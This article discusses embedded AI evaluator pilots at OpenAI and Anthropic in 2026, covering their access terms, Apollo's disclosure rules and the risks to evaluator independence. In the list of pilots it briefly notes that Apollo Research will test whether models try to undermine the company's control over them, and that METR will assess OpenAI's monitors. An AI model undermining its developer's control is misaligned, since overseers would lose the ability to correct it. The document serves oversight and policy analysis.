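Placing evaluators inside a company for weeks or months could solve several of these problems. They would have time to follow up odd results, and could talk to staff and use sensitive data on the company's own machines. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman followed Anthropic in promising these evaluators "employee-level" access. Within a week, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors,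 watchdogs want full access* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilots in November. They differ considerably in purpose:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is planned.
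- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internal states, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These terms give evaluators much more access than a week of querying a model through an interface. Depending on the project, evaluators may see source code, training data and versions of a model from different stages of training. Goodfire's work could also become an early trial of white-box access to a closed model, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

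The access is still narrower than an employee's. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but also welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to do this. A limited pilot is a sensible start as long as OpenAI treats it as a start. The first two pilots with fixed lengths could not have finished by early December, so their results can't yet show how well the arrangement works.

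OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research has the clearest public rules on disclosure. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the pilot.

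The right to report a refusal lets readers see that information is missing, but it doesn't supply that information. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitor was off for a month, but the logs are gone and OpenAI declines to confirm the story. The evaluator could report the refusal but not what the engineer said. A regulator with the power to question staff could go further.

Working inside a company also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. They depend on the company's employees for help and may come to share their assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. METR refuses payment for its assessments, but it accepts free computing credits and still needs companies to give it access.

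Some protections against leaks could make this worse. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, which might make other staff less willing to speak openly. They have also discussed banning embedded evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. A ban would reduce the risk of leaks, but there are few qualified evaluators, and it could make companies harder to compare.

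Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and that standard terms keep companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want new ways to pay for audits. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every frontier developer and assign the evaluators. The evaluators would still work inside the company, but an unwelcome report would be less likely to lose them their next job.
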